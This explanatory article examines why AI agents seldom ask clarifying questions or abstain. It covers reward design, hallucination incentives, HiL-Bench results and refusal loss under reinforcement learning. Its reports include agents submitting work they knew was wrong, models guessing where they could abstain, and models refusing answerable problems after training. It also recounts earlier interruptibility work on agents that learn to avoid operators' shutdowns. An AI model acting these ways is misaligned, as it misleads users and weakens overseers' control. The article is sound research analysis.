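A reward for completion alone may favor asking too much. An agent that already knows what the user wants can ask anyway and still score 1, so it has no reason to avoid unnecessary questions. Researchers who train agents with a simulated user often add a small penalty for each question for this reason. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained models to work out which item in a shop a customer was talking about. The models gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 point for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 points for each question.

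If the customer could mean either of two jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking which one and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If there is only one jacket, answering at once scores 1 and asking first scores 0.9. The 0.1-point deduction for asking works like the fee for bank reports, because it discourages only the questions that aren't worth the listener's time. In this game, a question that would resolve the ambiguity is worth asking whenever the model is less than 95% sure.

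GRPO also assigns credit crudely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same attempt become more or less likely together, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out. An excellent question becomes less likely if the agent then botches the repair. If such failures are no more common after questions than after guesses, they average out over many tasks, but they slow learning.

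### Groups in which no attempt asks

All of this assumes that the model sometimes asks a question. If it guesses in all eight attempts, the procedure can only compare guesses with each other. It makes successful guesses more likely and failed ones less likely, but the attempts provide no evidence about whether asking would have worked better.

Groups with no questions can easily become the usual case. If a model asks a question in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain none. If it asks in 0.1%, more than 99% will contain none. If a developer then connected the agent to a user who answers everything, the change would have little effect on training for a long time.

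People who have stopped speaking up are in a similar position, since the hot stove effect leaves them without new evidence about what would happen if they spoke up. But a silent worker can still see a colleague pull the cord and get help, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns only from its own attempts.

In another respect, the model is better off than a worker who has given up, because it samples its words partly at random and a training run may include many attempts. Over 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each, a model that asks 1% of the time would still ask in about 800 attempts. If one of these is the only attempt in its group to ask, and it succeeds along with two of the seven that guess, its advantage is +1.29. A few answered questions could therefore start a recovery.

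Rewarding questions directly, an obvious remedy, runs into the same difficulty. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer questions that were sometimes ambiguous. One of their added rewards measures how much the user's reply to a clarifying question increases the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. This helps the model learn which clarifying questions are useful, but it has no effect on an attempt that contains none.

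They therefore added a second reward. On an ambiguous query, an attempt gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear query, it loses 0.3 for asking. On ambiguous queries, this reward changes the advantages only if at least one attempt asks. If none do, every attempt loses 0.3 and the group's mean falls by the same amount, so each attempt's advantage stays the same.

The model's starting point should therefore matter. In Li and colleagues' study, one model never asked questions on the test queries before training. After training on answer quality alone, it asked on only 9% of the ambiguous queries, even though a simulated user answered its questions. When the researchers added both rewards, it asked on 87%. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model had first learned to ask by imitating good examples, and it mostly kept asking during GRPO. The two studies differ in too many ways to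 isolate the effect of the starting point, but both results are what the mechanism would predict.

Other researchers have avoided relying on completion rewards. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) were unsure whether simple outcome rewards could teach agents to ask good questions consistently. They used another language model to score the questions themselves for qualities such as relevance and clarity.

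### Why "I don't know" never pays

Kalai and colleagues studied a simpler choice, in which a model can answer a question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". They wanted to explain hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. In the first half of their paper, they argue that a model will produce some falsehoods just from learning to imitate text, especially about facts with no pattern, such as people's birthdays. In the second half, they ask why later training hasn't removed them.

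Part of their answer is a short proof. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p. So giving an answer that has any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, even if the chance is only 1 in 365, as when guessing a stranger's birthday.

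Suppose two models take a 100-question test and know the answers to the same 60 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a language model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

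They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. Instead, they propose changing the scoring of the main tests. Each question would state a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose

t/(1 − t)

points. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which seems to be a slip.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, the two choices are worth the same.

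On the imaginary test, the cautious model still scores 60. The guesser gains 64 points for its correct answers and loses 108 for its 36 wrong ones, for a total of −44. A target of 50% would mean a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% would mean a penalty of 9. A target of zero would mean no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers. The proposal is unusual mainly in stating the target in the question itself. Otherwise, a cautious model may do well on one test and badly on another for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. A model that is told the target can answer boldly when asked for its best guess and hold back when mistakes carry a large penalty.

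Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, but a developer could also use it in training. In the same eight attempts, with nobody answering questions, a target of 50% would make each wrong guess lose 1 point. The mean score would then be −0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.83. Asking scores 0, so its advantage would be +0.30, while the guesses would have an average advantage of −0.10. Training would therefore make the agent more likely to ask, even though nobody answered. With these eight attempts, this happens for any target above one third, the rate at which the guesses succeed.

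This is a penalty for misses. Employers often can't trace a miss to anyone, but in training each wrong answer comes from a known attempt. The penalty works even though the scorer can't tell a lucky guess from a checked answer, because the unlucky guesses now lose more reward than the lucky ones gain.

The proof applies to an agent's question only where the question scores 0, as an abstention does. An abstention ends the exchange, but an agent that asks, gets a useful answer and finishes the job hasn't abstained. The paper also excludes requests that are unclear because the user left something out, as when someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about cellphones. Many of the tasks on which an agent should ask involve such requests.

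The proof also shows only which response scores best, not how much real models have learned to guess from these tests. Kalai and colleagues support the claim that models learn to guess this way with their survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trained models under both kinds of scoring. Nature published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

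### Earlier work on agents that avoid interruption

Researchers worried about a related problem before language models could act as agents. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked what an agent would learn if people repeatedly interrupted its work. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarized the requirement by saying that an agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions".

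Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can earn a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The designers want it to go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time spent going out, the outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

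To solve this, they first treated an interruption as something that temporarily takes over the agent's actions, rather than as an event in the world like rain. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule. They compared two standard rules, both of which estimate an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. For that next step, Q-learning uses the best action available, whatever the agent actually does. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, including one that an operator forces on it.

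In one of their proofs, an agent in a very small world can choose between two jobs. The safe job earns 0.9 at every step, without interruptions. The risky job earns 1 at every step, but an operator may force the agent to take an action that earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the risky job is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, and the safe job is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the risky job is worth at most 1.75, which is less than the safe job.

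Sarsa learns the lower value, so the agent takes the safe job and avoids the operator. Q-learning still values the better job at 2, because it calculates the value as if the agent will be free to choose the best action next. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense, given enough exploration and a limit on how often interruptions occur early in learning. They also showed how to fix Sarsa by updating its estimate after an interruption with an action the agent would have chosen itself, instead of the forced one.

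They left open whether the same could easily be done for methods, such as GRPO, that adjust an agent's behavior directly without first estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, included one with a button that disables the off switch. A safely interruptible agent should have no reason to press the button. The paper classed policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, but noted that a simple change can sometimes fix them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definitions to several agents that learn at the same time.

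These results are now mainly of historical interest for escalation. They concern small worlds or idealized agents, and a person decides when to stop the agent. More recent work on clarification uses GRPO and similar methods to train language models that decide for themselves when to stop and ask.

The old remedy doesn't fit that choice very well either. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it would neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. But an agent that escalates has to seek an interruption when it needs one. If training ignored everything that followed a question, the agent would no longer learn that asking ends an attempt with a score of 0, but it also wouldn't learn that an answer can let it finish a job when its own guess would have only a one-in-three chance of being right.

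## The argument that agents' silence is a missing skill

Some people find the comparison between a silent AI agent and a frightened worker misleading. An agent has no career to protect and no colleagues who remember its last false alarm, and its developer can change the reward that shaped its behavior. These critics think a simpler explanation is that agents often stay silent because they haven't noticed a problem.

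Suppose a missing requirement gives a job a 90% chance of going wrong, but the agent acts as if the chance were 1%. If it asks only when it puts the risk at 80% or more, it doesn't ask. Lowering that threshold to 2% would make a nervous worker much more willing to speak up, but this agent still wouldn't ask. It needs a better estimate of the risk, and changing how people respond to needless questions won't provide one.

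If agents have learned to avoid asking, we would expect them to sometimes express doubts in their reasoning without raising them, and to ask good questions when firmly told to ask. If they lack the skill, we would expect them to overlook missing information and their questions to often be unhelpful. The same model could have both problems, and they could share a cause, because training that never rewards questions does little to teach a model when it needs to ask one.

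### How HiL-Bench hides information

The most detailed evidence comes from HiL-Bench, a benchmark of 300 tasks that the data company Scale AI released in April 2026 (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, *HIL-BENCH*, 2026). In half of the tasks, an agent must change the code of a real software project, and in the other half it must write an SQL database query. All the tasks came from existing benchmarks and were originally well specified. Human annotators then hid three to five pieces of information, which the researchers call blockers, in each task, for a total of 1,131.

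About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. One task is to count "quick pit stops," with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

The annotators rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or guessing. They excluded common defaults, such as three retries, because an experienced programmer would guess them. A task qualified only if reference models failed at least 95% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model succeeded about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

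Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the SQL tasks and a way to ask questions but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access.

An agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, but a second language model answers them. This model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers gets the answer to only one. Compared with human annotators' judgments, the model's precision was 97% and its recall 91%.

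Under the earlier rule, asking is clearly the better choice on HiL-Bench, because a guess almost never succeeds and a well-aimed question usually gets a useful answer. An agent that stays silent here is therefore not responding sensibly to the task. Either it hasn't noticed that information is missing, or it is following a habit of guessing that it picked up elsewhere.

The benchmark's score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

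Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

### What the first models did

The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

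| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | SQL | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
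| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Pass rates fell from 67–91% with full information to 1–39% when the models had to decide whether to ask. But a model has to resolve every blocker to pass, which makes modest weaknesses look much larger. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, and always solves the task once it has found them all. It would pass about 14% of the time (0.61⁴) on a single attempt and about 36% of the time if given three attempts, which is close to Claude's result on SQL. If its chance of finding each blocker rose to 80%, its three-attempt pass rate would rise to 79%.

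Recall and precision are therefore more informative than the pass rates. The two GPT models missed about three quarters or more of the blockers, although slightly over half of their few questions were relevant. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per SQL task, and those tasks had about four blockers each. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per SQL task, but nearly two thirds were irrelevant.

Ask-F1 also depends on how needless questions are weighed against missed blockers. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Claude on software tasks, 36% against 30%, because Claude asked many more needless questions. Suppose, as in the assembly-line example, that a needless question is a loss of 1 and a missed blocker is a loss of 50. If each discovered blocker took one relevant question, then for every 100 blockers Claude would find 35 and ask roughly 97 needless questions, for a net gain of about 1,630. GPT-5.4 would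 find 27 and ask roughly 25 needless questions, for a net gain of about 1,330. A user with those losses should prefer Claude, despite its lower score.

### What went wrong in the failed attempts

The system prompt, the standing instructions the harness gives a model, told every agent that a knowledgeable person was available and that it should ask about anything it couldn't resolve itself. To find out why this wasn't enough, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts.

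The GPT models mostly worked confidently from false beliefs. On SQL tasks without ask_human, wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures, and access to the tool made little difference. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge, apparently without recognizing that it had changed the task. This favors the missing-skill view, because a model can't hold back a question if it doesn't notice that information is missing.

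Another of GPT-5.4's attempts fits the other view better. The model had read in the documentation that a column called "economic_resilience" didn't exist in the live database, but it built its query on that column anyway. It didn't have to discover the problem for itself. A model trained with rewards for completing tasks might well invent an answer here, but one attempt can't establish that this is why it happened.

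The best-known finding is that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures". These are attempts in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up or handed in work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. If Claude knew it was stuck, it didn't lack the skill to notice the problem. Its behavior looks much more like that of the Detroit worker who knew that the part was wrong and let the car go.

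But the figure is 9 of 20 failures on SQL tasks, and it comes from runs in which Claude had no ask_human tool and so had no one to ask. The same runs contained 97 failures of reasoning. Claude's behavior still counts as a kind of silence, because it could have said in its final answer that the task was impossible. When Claude had the tool, the share was 40%, or 8 of 20.

Other models also submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong. With ask_human available, this happened in 12 of GPT-5.3 Codex's SQL failures, 11 of Gemini's and 6 of GPT-5.4 Pro's. Unlike these models, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done. These cases support the view that agents sometimes suppress a doubt, but they are a small minority of the failures.

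Claude's other problems had little to do with either view. Without ask_human, in 33 of its 40 tool-use failures it kept exploring and never took the decisive step, such as running the query. On SQL, Gemini was willing to ask, but its questions were often too broad to get an answer, which is clearly a lack of skill.

Every model found fewer than 40% of the blockers in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with the usual solution, whereas the meaning of a company's database columns is more obviously missing. This explanation can support the missing-skill argument, since it describes a failure to notice gaps, but it can also support the argument that training encouraged guessing, since common solutions are the guesses most likely to have succeeded during training.

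### Teaching a model to ask

If the problem is a missing skill, practice should help. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They ran separate experiments for SQL and software, each with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of an attempt, it also gained the share of blockers it had asked about. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one is worth 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. The threshold rule then says to ask whenever the chance of hitting a blocker exceeds

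0.1 / (0.1 + 0.55),

or about 15%. An agent that never asks scores 0. One that finds all four blockers with four questions scores 2.2, and one that needs 50 questions scores −2.4. The penalty therefore stops the model from flooding the user, but a fairly weak suspicion is still worth raising.

This reward gives no points for completing the task, yet the trained model passed more of the test tasks and asked better questions. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, according to a summary by Elfeki and colleagues, who call poor help-seeking "a training problem, not a capability problem". Both precision and recall improved.

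A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions about software, and one trained only on software asked better questions about SQL, though the gains were smaller than on the kind of task each had practiced. The researchers conclude that the models learned to detect uncertainty they couldn't resolve, rather than just learning rules such as "ask what this column means".

That claim goes a little further than the experiment supports. Every task contained at least three blockers, so the model could have learned that something is always missing, or how to phrase a question narrowly enough for the ask_human model to accept it. Either lesson would carry over from databases to software. A better test would include tasks with no blockers and check whether the trained model asks no questions on them. The test sets were also small, so each task accounted for more than three percentage points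 of the pass rate.

The experiment supports the claim that developers can change an agent's behavior by changing its reward, which is much harder to do with a frightened workforce. But it doesn't show how the model came to ask so little. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a second copy of Qwen3 on the same tasks, rewarding only completion, and check whether it asked less than before.

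### The same models with different instructions

People usually run coding agents in commercial harnesses, which differ in how easily the model can ask questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With the default settings, Claude Code passed 3% of tasks and Codex passed 7%.

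Both products, like Google's Antigravity, already had a tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. This suits a user who wants to settle everything first and then leave, but most HiL-Bench gaps appear only after the agent has started working.

The researchers then added their own ask_human tool and instructions on when and how to ask. One version of the instructions told the agent that it must ask, that it would fail the task if it didn't, and that it must not infer an answer from the existing code. Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt, and its pass rate was 12%.

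Claude Code responded better to the ban on inference alone. Its usual instruction let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer, and it often did. Removing that permission improved its pass rate by 22%, which must be a relative increase, since even the best instructions only got it to 15%. The same change did little for Codex, which was already asking nearly as many questions as it was going to.

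Instructions don't change what a model learned in training. If GPT-5.5 could pass 53% of the tasks after reading a few more paragraphs of instructions, it already had much of the skill it needed, and something in the default setup had kept it from using that skill. For Codex, the missing-skill view therefore explains less than HiL-Bench first suggested. The result also counts against the view that training has made silence a fixed trait, because a firm instruction overcame much of it.

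However, the instruction gave the agents a hint. "You will fail this task if you do not ask" is true of every HiL-Bench task but false of many ordinary ones, where believing it would lead an agent to pester the user. Even with this help, Codex remained well below what models achieve with full information. Claude Code improved only a little, so its results are more compatible with a lack of skill, or with a trained preference for working things out alone that instructions can't easily change.

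The harness matters even without special instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 29% in SWE-agent, the simpler research harness used for the original benchmark. Claude did better there than in Anthropic's own product with the best instructions the researchers could find, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same tasks.

A larger comparison points the same way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested every combination of five models and four harnesses in 20,160 runs, most of them on tasks with unclear or missing information. The average rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. The larger spread between harnesses is mainly due to NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6% of runs. The other three differed little, averaging between 8.5% and 10.7%.

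*AM-Bench* also contains the clearest case of agents missing a gap they had little chance of noticing. In one version of each task, the researchers left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files. The agents completed 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than when they knew the rule, but broke the missing rule in about 95% of runs. They rarely asked for clarification. Nothing in the request suggested that a rule was missing, so a better reward or harness might not have prompted the right question. When the goal was missing, agents asked far more often.

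### How often Claude Code asks real users

Benchmark designers decide how much information to withhold, so their results don't measure how often agents ask questions in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person was present to answer. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

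In everyday use, Claude Code often stops to ask the user something. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Many of its questions therefore concerned choices it had already identified, which are easier to raise than the hidden gaps in HiL-Bench.

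A comparison with interruptions can't measure how many questions Claude should have asked but didn't. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases, Claude must have failed to ask a question it should have, and the user happened to step in. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before starting, may affect the numbers. The company also used Claude to classify the sessions.

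Anthropic trains Claude to ask by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming, according to a separate company post on how it builds agents. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, also favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". The company treats the difference between simple and complex tasks as a sign that this training works.

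That inference is weak, because complex tasks contain more to ask about, and an agent without the training might also ask twice as often on them. To support it, Anthropic would need to compare Claude with a version that hadn't had the training. But the training does mean that at least one major developer doesn't train its agents on completion alone, so the eight-attempt example, in which a question always ended in a score of 0, doesn't describe everything that shapes Claude.

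A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude made the other 30% or so of the decisions about what to do, and an outsider can't tell how many of those the user would have wanted to make.

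### How current models compare

Early results from other benchmarks had already suggested that a model's tendency to ask depends on the setting. Trinh and colleagues thought each model family had a stable pattern, with GPT models reluctant to ask. But *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three slightly older models on incomplete office tasks, with 100 sessions each, and found otherwise. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

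Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench itself. On December 5, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4. These appear to be pass rates over three attempts.

Some of this improvement is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the test or the scoring seems to have changed. Scale has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. An attempt fails if the agent overlooks even one blocker, so a moderate improvement in recall can greatly raise the pass rate. In the earlier four-blocker example, a recall of about 79% would match Fable 5.2's score.

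Even allowing for this, the best models have gone from failing most of these tasks to passing more than three quarters. Within months, developers overcame much of whatever kept agents quiet in early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that silence is an unavoidable result of rewarding agents for their work, but it doesn't settle whether developers taught agents a missing skill or undid a habit of staying quiet.

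General ability doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make agents ask well. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 48%, while the larger V4 Pro scored 38%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, no better than the two versions before it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, slightly below GPT-5.5. Scores should have risen more steadily if asking well came with greater intelligence. The uneven progress is consistent with a skill that improves when developers train for it.

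Current models do even better when told to clarify the requirements first. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance site Upwork. Nine models questioned a simulated client before writing any code. Each model then answered questions about the client's requirements in one run and built the software without further help in another.

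GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored about 84%. The agents didn't have to decide whether to ask, since their instructions required it, but they had to work out what to ask and understand the answers. They were worse at building what the client wanted. Astra's software passed all the tests in 67 of the 100 tasks, Opus 5's in 63 and Fable 5.1's in 60.

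## What happened to asking and refusing in training experiments

The HiL-Bench training experiment left open whether completion rewards had caused the model to ask so rarely. To find out, researchers have to measure how often a model asks or refuses before and after training. Those measurements show whether training removed the behavior or only failed to create it. A developer may only need to protect a behavior that a model already has, but has to teach one that it lacks.

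Most of the evidence from before and after training is about refusals, which are easier to study than questions because they don't need a reply.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Two were base models not trained to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and two were already instruction-trained (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The largest has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

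In the standard version of the training, a correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored 0. Kalai and colleagues criticized this right-or-wrong grading in benchmarks. The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contained 600 math word problems, and the second 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The third contained 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and that people had then checked.

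All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of the unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. Refusals were uncommon even before training, when the models' average rates over the three tests were between zero and about 20%. Afterward, 11 of the 12 rates (four models on three tests) were below 10%, and most were close to zero.

A refusal scores below average whenever some answers succeed, like an unanswered question in the earlier eight-attempt example. That is reasonable for problems that have answers. But standard training never rewarded a refusal, so it gave the models no signal about when to refuse, and they also answered problems that had no answer.

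The test counted a refusal only if the model gave exactly "I don't know." as its final answer, so a model that pointed out the missing fact in other words got no credit. These rates may therefore understate how many of the unanswerable questions the models recognized, both before and after training.

### Mixing in problems that have no answer

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" scored 1 and any other answer scored 0. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result after standard training, then the result with the 10% mix. The first three columns show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last shows accuracy on a 2023 math competition.

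| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models had almost never refused unanswerable questions, but now refused most of them. The largest drop in accuracy was 10 percentage points, on a competition with only 40 problems. On the other four sets of answerable problems, no model lost more than 5 points.

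The new reward also favors giving up on very hard problems. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and a the model's chance of solving it if it does have an answer. Refusing then scores u on average, and answering scores (1 − u) × a, so refusing pays when

u > a / (1 + a).

If the model would solve a problem nine times in ten, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only when u is above 47%. The threshold drops to 9% for a problem it would solve one time in ten. Since 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, refusing such a hard problem would have the higher expected reward even if nothing seemed to be missing. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, though a model gives up few correct answers by refusing problems it almost never solves.

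The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when they made up 30% of its training. A likely reason is that a model has to say "I don't know" before it can be rewarded for it, and this one almost never did. With only 1% unanswerable problems in training, all four models refused no more than about 25% of unanswerable questions.

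The two instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within the first 50 steps of training. This speed suggests that they could already recognize many unanswerable problems and mainly lacked an incentive to report them. But all the answerable test questions were about math, so the study doesn't show how often the trained models would refuse factual questions that do have answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% refusal rate could partly reflect a tendency to refuse any question that isn't about math.

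### The stage of training at which abstention fell

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. In one, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Replies that expressed doubt or asked for clarification instead of giving a definite answer counted as abstention. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels about 88% of the time on a sample.

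The most informative comparison was between copies of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its later training. On most kinds of questions, abstention rose as the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between pairs of answers. It fell in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program could check. This is better evidence of loss than the hallucination tax study, because the model had been getting better at abstaining until reinforcement learning began. A 70-billion-parameter version showed a consistent pattern, so the effect isn't limited to very small models.

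Abstention on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, instead fell sharply in the first stage, when the model was imitating example answers and earned no rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions. An agent would most need to ask for help on these questions, so completion rewards can't be the only cause of silence.

*AbstentionBench* reports that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Both learned to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, not from rewards, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the effects of completion rewards. R1 was trained with rewards for correct answers, and the two models may have learned from it to abstain less often.

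The reasoning models often expressed doubts while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer. s1.1 in particular also expressed doubts about questions it could answer, so these doubts may not mean that a model noticed a problem and didn't report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Instructions help somewhat. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when to abstain, both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstained more often, so training hadn't erased the ability.

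*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also found that the reasoning models tended to abstain less well. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, which suggests that they kept looking for an answer instead of concluding that there wasn't one. None of these experiments trained a frontier model, so it is still unknown how much abstention the largest models lose during training.

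### Paying a little for "I don't know"

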